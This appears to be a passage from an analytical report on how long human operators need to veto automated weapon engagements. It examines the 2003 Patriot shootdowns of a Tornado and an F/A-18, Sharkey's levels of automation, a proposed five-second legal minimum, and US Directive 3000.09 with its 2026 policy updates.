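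| Manual control | 11 to 12 s for a collision manoeuvre | Highest time pressure and physical demand when pilots typed in each altitude; less of both with quick entry | No machine proposal to check, but pilots failed to follow 26 to 36% of correct instructions | Nothing happens | Unusual situations that the automation cannot handle* |

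## Very short veto windows in air defence

An air-defence crew has no safe fallback while it decides, whereas a cooling plant can usually stay at 7 °C without harm while its operator thinks. If the crew holds fire while a ballistic missile approaches, the missile lands. The interceptor also needs time to reach the missile, so the crew may have only seconds to decide. Some air-defence systems therefore select a target and fire by themselves unless an operator stops them.

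Patriot, a US Army system of radars, control stations and missile launchers, can work this way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Official inquiries examined the causes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, added an account from inside the Army in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

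### How Patriot divides the work

When Patriot's radar detects an object, its software classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another kind of threat. The results appear as icons on a screen in the control station, according to MIT Technology Review. Operators are supposed to add what the software lacks, such as knowledge of the rules of engagement and of who else is flying nearby. A battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations, and an Air Force authority above it controls permission to engage.

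In *semi-automatic* mode, Patriot needs the operator's approval before it fires. In *automatic* mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. This is close to a timed veto, although the length of the window depends on the approaching object. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile after launch, but only while it is in flight.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US missile-defence system of the 1970s designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once a person authorised Safeguard to start, its computers did most of the remaining work. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely, so when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode.

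Crews began to use the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile involved too many steps for an operator to take part in each one in the time available. Hawley says that the mode's apparent success made the Army complacent. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned against relying on it, but the Army went on to reduce the training and experience of its crews. The mode was also mostly all-or-nothing, so operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over.

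### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first incident. Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

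The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little about false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had.

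*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) is a radio system that sends a coded question to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The missing reply was already one of the software's criteria for recognising a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

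The British summary says the battery was operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode". Both terms meant that the battery was working without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. They did not refer to automatic fire, though readers can easily take them that way. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and saw less of the surrounding air traffic as a result.

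The official accounts describe a human decision to fire. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, and American Forces Press Service (2004) reported the same conclusion from the US investigation, which found no negligence by the crew. Neither account says whether the battery was in automatic mode. It may have been, since Hawley blames both incidents on the Army's reliance on that mode, but the evidence doesn't show that this missile launched because nobody objected.

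### The F/A-18

The mode is clearer in the second incident. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. They left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby. The software could then select a target to engage but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

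Hawley gives no figure for the time between the order and the launch. A longer interval would have helped only if the director had realised it was a veto window, and he seems to have thought the decision to fire was still to come. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and says the board judged with hindsight. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

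The standby arrangement put an approval step in front of an automatic system, but the command for that step had another ordinary meaning.

### Training, display and procedure

The failures behind the two incidents only partly overlap.

| Kind of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and display | Very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile; a symbol that showed the aircraft as one | A false track shown as a ballistic missile |
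| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | The director did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do in automatic mode |
| Procedure | Rules that allowed self-defence on a weak classification; a missing IFF code; air routes planned without regard to the batteries | Launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode |
| Equipment | IFF failed without warning the aircrew; the battery had no communications suite | Electromagnetic interference with the radar |

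The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly, as it had in many exercises. It found that Patriot, ships and radar aircraft did not share information well enough to build a common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

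The board also judged that a largely automatic way of working, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited the war in Iraq poorly. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about 0.005%. But with so few enemy missiles, those two mistakes made up

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

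of the engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%. The software could therefore be equally accurate in both wars, while an operator in the first would have much more reason to doubt each target.

### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a short veto is unacceptable for weapons. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts the older scales of automation into five levels:

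1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. The program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto it.
5. The program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey's level 4, which gives the operator a restricted time to veto an attack, corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Sharkey argues that the time limit reinforces automation bias because it rules out deliberate reasoning, which is slow, needs attention, and breaks down under stress or time pressure. The operator is left with automatic reasoning, which is fast but leads people to suppress doubt, invent a coherent story from fragments, favour suggestions they have already received, and ignore missing evidence. He adds that attacking unless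 somebody objects undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians.

He also rejects level 3, which requires human approval, because in an experiment with simulated Tomahawk missiles, operators approving recommendations became markedly less accurate when the computer was wrong. He might accept level 2 if operators had enough time to deliberate over the list. At any level, he wants the human to understand the target's surroundings, notice changes since planning, take an active part in the attack, and have a quick way to abort it.

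Sharkey cites both Patriot shootdowns as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto, although he misdates them to 2004. The Tornado shootdown fits his psychological explanation well, because the crew accepted the system's wrong label and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. But they apparently chose to fire, so the incident is better evidence of the dangers of hurried approval than of a hurried veto. The Patriot did fire automatically at the F/A-18, but the problem was that the director misunderstood what his order would do, not that he reviewed the target too quickly. He didn't know that his review was the last one before launch.

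### The reply from defenders of automatic defence

Hawley agrees with much of this criticism but still supports highly automated air defence. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that has to approve each engagement may be overwhelmed and let some through. Crews can also trust the machine too little and intervene so often that they keep it from working. Without a veto design, crews would still make errors, but those errors would let missiles land instead of causing wrong launches.

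A simple calculation shows the strength of this reply. Suppose a ballistic missile that gets through kills 20 people on average and a wrong engagement kills 2. If nobody has examined the track, firing is better than holding fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds

2 / (20 + 2) ≈ 9%

In Iraq, nine of the ten tracks that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Firing unless the operator vetoed it would therefore have been a reasonable default for this kind of track, even with the loss of the F/A-18.

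The calculation doesn't justify firing as early as possible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting would probably have corrected the error even without deliberation, because the radar would have collected more evidence. The crew could have waited longer and still defended themselves, much as the F-16's ground-collision system waits until the last safe moment. The case for automatic fire against ballistic missiles also doesn't extend to anti-radiation missiles, for which Patriot's criteria were so broad that a landing aircraft met them.

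Nine missiles in 30 days was also far from a saturation attack, so the war showed that Patriot could hit missiles, but not that its crews would have been overwhelmed without the automatic mode. After the second incident, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every engagement. Hawley says this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and in effect took Patriot out of combat. This arrangement also went largely untested, because no more missiles came that needed shooting down.

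A compromise that allows automatic fire against missiles but requires approval against aircraft can only be as safe as the classification of targets. Authority over the batteries in the second incident was already divided partly in this way, with an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. This did not protect the F/A-18, because the software had reported a missile where there was none.

The defence also depends on training. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of its rules. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and added oversight to engagement decisions. But by 2017 Hawley still thought the training was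 too short, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### A five-second minimum

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The article is undated, but it discusses events of March 2026 and was online by late August. It opens with an imagined naval officer who approves a strike after reading only the computer's 94% confidence score, before she can ask what the other 6% contains.

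The default minimum veto window would be five seconds for lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when time is not critical. Commanders could waive this minimum for operational reasons or require a longer window. Viteznik excludes systems that intercept incoming munitions, including vehicle defences that destroy rockets within milliseconds and guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds.

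She bases the lower end of her range on research on drivers who resume control of automated cars. She says that people cannot build even minimal awareness of the situation in less than about 3 seconds, and that their understanding improves until about 7 seconds. She bases the upper end on research on combat identification, in which people were significantly worse at identifying targets when position updates were delayed by about 10 seconds.

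Neither line of evidence establishes a limit for weapons. The takeover experiments showed that distracted drivers can need far longer than five seconds to check surrounding traffic. The combat research concerns old information, but an operator who watches a live display for 10 seconds has newer information at the end, so the finding does not show that 10 seconds of thought is too long.

Viteznik also says that the Patriot operator had less than 10 seconds between detecting the Tornado and the missile's impact. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry is the better source because it had access to witnesses, the aircraft's data recorder and the US investigation. If its figure is right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing, because the crew already had much longer. Viteznik accepts that five seconds might not have prevented the accident,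 and argues only that some minimum makes prevention possible.

Viteznik's exception for defences against incoming munitions is a more serious problem, because Patriot classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. If the machine's classification decided which rule applied, both launches would probably have been exempt, even though the aircraft had people on board. A rule that protects people from misclassification needs some other trigger, such as a known flight corridor for friendly aircraft or a check by a separate sensor.

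Five seconds is sometimes enough for a small check. The pilots of the simulated drone usually answered within that time, but they were already at the screen and never saw a bad proposal. An operator who is watching the track and knows what to look for might notice that it lies inside a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. Calling headquarters, comparing two sensors or finding out why an IFF reply is missing would usually take longer. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels only 1.25 kilometres in five seconds, compared with 15 in a minute, so its path may not yet show whether it is landing or attacking.

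The rule would still have some use because it would forbid instantaneous authorisation, and an inspector could check compliance from a log if the clock started when the recommendation appeared on the operator's screen. But it would apply mainly to decisions that are not time-critical, where five seconds is hard to defend as enough. Designers might also treat the legal minimum as the normal window, although Viteznik intends it only as a floor. The proposal does not specify what happens when the five seconds end, so a system that then fires if the operator has not responded and a system that keeps waiting for approval could both comply.

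### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* as one that can select and engage targets by itself but lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". US military policy therefore specifies the result an operator must be able to achieve, but sets no minimum time that the operator must have to intervene.

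The directive has several other requirements that affect a veto:

- The system must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. Otherwise, it must stop or get further input from the operator.
- The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take.
- The system must show its status clearly and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
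- The military must test the system in realistic conditions and certify that its operators have the necessary training.

The rules on interfaces apply directly to the F/A-18 incident. A display reading "automatic mode: a ready launcher will fire" might have helped the tactical director more than five extra seconds would have. The testing rules apply to the Tornado incident, since a realistic test would have included friendly aircraft descending with broken IFF equipment.

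Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems from this review if they defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing, training and interfaces. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

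A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

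Congress may write part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would make the principle harder for the department to drop, but designers would still choose the length of the veto window unless the final law defines the phrase.

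Military planners have considered giving operators a smaller role. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. It contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

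International rules are unlikely to set a minimum veto window soon. In September, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. One safeguard would have required a human to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike.
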